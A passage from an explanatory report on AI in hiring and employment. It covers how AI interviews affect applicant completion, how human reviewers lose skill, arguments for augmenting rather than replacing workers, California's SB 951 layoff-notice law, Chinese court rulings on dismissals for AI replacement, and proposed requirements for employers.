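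Telling applicants that AI, rather than a person, would assess their recordings lowered completion by only about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The recorded format caused most of the drop in completion. Strong applicants were also affected, with completion falling from 92 to 44 per cent among those with the top 10 per cent of résumé scores. Women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recording, although men and women had been about equally likely to confirm their interest.

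In a separate experiment with 606 people, those who imagined an invitation to record their answers thought it less fair than an invitation to a live interview. They also guessed that the employer had invited more of their competitors (35 per cent of applicants, compared with 21 per cent). If the employer has invited only a few people, it could correct this guess by telling applicants the number. Human review may help with fairness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejections, though the studies do not show that more people would finish the interview.

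### Reviewers who lose practice

People who stop making a judgment themselves gradually become less able to check it. A recruiter who has interviewed 500 people can tell when an answer sounds rehearsed. If she spends the next three years approving an AI's reports, she may lose that ability, and a colleague hired in the meantime will never acquire it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle its hardest failures while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled.

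A small decline in skill can turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. The reviewers in the earlier example spoiled 45 correct outputs, so they had to fix more than 45 errors to be useful. If lack of practice lowers the number they fix from 50 to 40, they do more harm than good, but their overrides fall only from 95 to 85, which a manager would hardly notice.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations they did without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so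 a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Skill seems to protect people against bad advice. In a mammography experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions, and the more experienced radiologists were misled less. The experiment covered a single sitting, so it did not measure loss of skill over time. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters did not measure this either. The recruiters spent less time on each application when their AI was better, but they may still have been able to judge the applications and chosen not to make the effort.

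No study cited here has followed recruiters or managers for years to see whether using AI weakens their judgment, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not cover long-term effects on skill. AI may also improve some skills, for instance if a recruiter gets quick feedback on her mistakes. The risk is plausible enough to justify cheap precautions, but an employer should measure the loss of skill before spending heavily to prevent it.

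The skills workers risk losing depend on how their employer divides the work between them and the AI. In Jabarian and Henkel's study, recruiters stopped conducting interviews but still assessed them. If the AI also summarised and scored the interviews, they would lose practice at both. Recruiters using micro1 could open the video and transcript of each interview, but Aka and colleagues say they usually did not.

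### The case for augmenting workers

Whether AI should replace the workers themselves depends on different considerations. The case for augmenting them has five steps:

1. Employers bargain with workers because they need them.
2. AI that does a worker's job reduces that need, while AI that makes the worker better at it increases the need.
3. Workers with little bargaining power get a smaller share of what AI produces and cannot easily resist bad treatment.
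4. Work is worth something to people beyond their pay.
5. Employers will replace people more often than is good for society unless something restrains them.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made most of this argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after the mathematician Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He argued that too many engineers try to build machines that imitate people, which makes it easier to replace people with machines, and that those who lose their economic power this way also lose the political power to change the situation. The value of work to the person is a separate reason to favor augmentation over replacement, and it would apply even if the state replaced every lost wage.

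Software that can replace a worker weakens her bargaining position, but software that augments her work does not always strengthen it. Suppose a clerk earns €3,500 a month and brings in €5,000. If software can do the whole job for €2,000, she cannot credibly threaten to leave over her pay. Software that instead raises what she brings in to €6,500 improves her position if only experienced clerks can use it well. It worsens her position if a trainee on €2,500 can achieve the same with it, even though a person still does the job. A designer who wants to protect her therefore has to consider who else could do the job with the software.

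Bargaining power also matters to the freedom and dignity of workers who keep their jobs, because the legal rights described earlier help least when people are afraid to use them.

Jobs vary greatly in what they give people besides a wage. Many people get skill, company and recognition from their work, and redundancy pay does not replace these. The benefits of sealing a package every six seconds are less clear. These differences are a reason to keep particular tasks rather than every task, and the people who do them are the best judges of which to keep. A nurse, for example, may be glad to hand over paperwork but refuse to stop caring for patients.

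Employers replace too many people when they do not bear the full cost. If an employer saves €6,000 in total by replacing a clerk who then loses €20,000 in wages while looking for work, the replacement is profitable for the employer but a loss overall. Brynjolfsson adds that the American tax system favours machines, because it taxes wages more heavily than capital. Some replacements may still be justified, since an employer who saves €200,000 could pay the worker generous compensation.

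### Objections to augmentation

Augmenting some workers can put others out of work. Suppose twelve recruiters each fill 100 vacancies a year, 1,200 in total, and AI lets each fill 150. If the number of vacancies stays the same, the employer needs only eight recruiters. It can cut four jobs and still truthfully say that it has augmented everyone who remains. If cheaper recruitment brings in 600 more vacancies, all twelve stay. Whether augmentation saves jobs depends on demand for the work, which the tool's designer does not control. An employer that promises augmentation should say how many jobs it expects to keep.

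Full automation may also be more accurate. In the table above, the recruiter and AI pair that failed the test made ten more mistakes per 1,000 applications than the AI alone, and some of those mistakes denied good applicants an interview. Keeping a recruiter in that role would protect her job but harm those applicants. The employer should instead move her from scoring to reading the random sample and answering applicants who object. A dismissal still requires a hearing, even if the AI alone is more accurate.

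Some work is so dangerous that replacing workers with machines is the humane choice. A mine operator that can send a robot to inspect an unstable tunnel should not send a miner to preserve his job, but it owes him other work or compensation. The employer also has to check how automation affects the workers who remain. Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses, for example, had more sprains and strains.

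These objections defeat a general rule against replacement, but not the narrower conclusion that an employer should show what a replacement achieves and should not leave the worker to bear the resulting losses.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

No one has a reliable count of how many people have lost their jobs to AI. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a state bill, employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for layoffs, but legislators lack dependable data on when and where it contributes. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear that a firm is adopting AI than that it is losing customers, while others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

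*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records, which do not depend on what employers say. It reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to employment in less exposed ones. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This fits the distinction between replacement and augmentation, although other changes in the same occupations could have contributed. It also suggests that employers may begin replacing workers by not advertising jobs, which layoff counts would not include.

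California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, should improve the count a little. State law already requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, meaning 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that has employed at least 75 in the past year. It also requires notice when an employer closes such a site or moves it 100 miles or more. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) adds that if AI or other automation replacing jobs is a substantial cause, the notice must:

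- carry the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement";
- give the number, occupations and location of the people laid off for this reason;
- list the tasks that the technology will take over;
- name the type of technology.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices. The law doesn't specify a start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027.

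An employer can easily avoid the rule by laying off 40 people on 1 March and another 40 on 5 April, which keeps it below the threshold both times. The law also doesn't define "substantial part", and the employer makes the first judgment about what caused the layoffs. If few notices to the department mention AI, the reason may be that AI caused few layoffs or that few employers admitted its role.

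CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there, protected them from dismissal without good cause during the notice period, and required employers to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law only calls for the department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028. It makes some replacements visible but doesn't forbid them or make them more expensive.

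Chinese rulings have given individual workers more protection. Zhou, a quality supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) checking the output of language models. When AI took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, which he thought was too little. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that an arbitration panel, a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court all found the dismissal unlawful.

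Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances, such as a relocation or merger, makes the contract impossible to perform. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify as such a change, and that other work at a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. It also noted that the company had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

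The ruling is narrower than the headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*. A company might still win such a case if it were in real financial trouble or had offered the worker a comparable post. Zhou had asked for more money, not his job back, so the ruling makes replacing a worker more expensive but does not prevent it.

The other well-known Chinese case is an arbitration award. A man had collected map data by hand for a Beijing employer since 2009, and in early 2024 the employer switched to automated collection, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not shift the risk of that choice onto him. This is a good answer to employers who say they had no choice about AI. But a firm whose competitors have all halved their costs with AI has less of a choice than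 the panel implied, and requiring it to keep every worker might put it out of business.

### Requirements before a task changes hands

For every task in a hiring or management procedure, the deployer should write down whether AI, a person or both will do it, and what the person is expected to add. The description should be specific enough to check against the logs, such as "The AI asks the standard questions, and the recruiter scores the answers from the transcript before seeing any AI score." "The recruiter reviews the AI's assessment" is too vague. If recruiters open only 3 per cent of the transcripts, the description is false.

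Before a tool goes into regular use, the deployer should test whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, using similar cases with known outcomes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, the comparison needs about 1,100 cases in each group. Few employers have that many, so the provider should run the test across several customers and give each one the results for its kind of job. The provider should repeat the test after major updates, since a pair that passed with last year's model may fail with a stronger one.

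To stay in practice, reviewers should decide a share of cases without AI, perhaps one in ten, and conduct some interviews themselves. The deployer should include cases whose correct answer it already knows and compare reviewers' accuracy on them from year to year. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75 to 65 per cent takes about 330 of these known-answer cases each year, or 33 per reviewer in a team of ten. If accuracy does not fall, the employer can reduce the share of cases decided without AI. New recruiters should start with a larger share because they have not already learned to decide without AI.

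Any employer that uses AI interviews should let applicants choose a human interviewer instead. If 78 per cent choose the AI, as they did in the Philippines, recruiters will need to interview only 220 out of 1,000 applicants. The choice must not affect anyone's score. The employer should keep an early interview short, save the long one for people with a real chance of the job, and record who drops out at each step. An auditor can then check whether men and women drop out at different rates, which the selection rates of those who finished would not show.

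Before automating any tasks, the employer should tell workers and their representatives which tasks it plans to automate, what evidence it has that the AI does them well, and how many jobs it expects to keep. Its count of lost jobs should include vacancies it no longer fills as well as layoffs. Workers should be able to propose a different division of tasks between themselves and the AI. Before considering dismissal, the employer should offer anyone whose job disappears comparable work, with training if necessary. Zhou's employer would not have met this standard, because the pay it offered was not comparable.

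Consulting workers about an AI system matters most before the employer buys it, because an employer that has signed a three-year contract has little reason to listen. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that in 2026 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have given public-sector unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members. An auditor can check whether consultation happened in time by comparing the date of the first meeting with the date on the contract.
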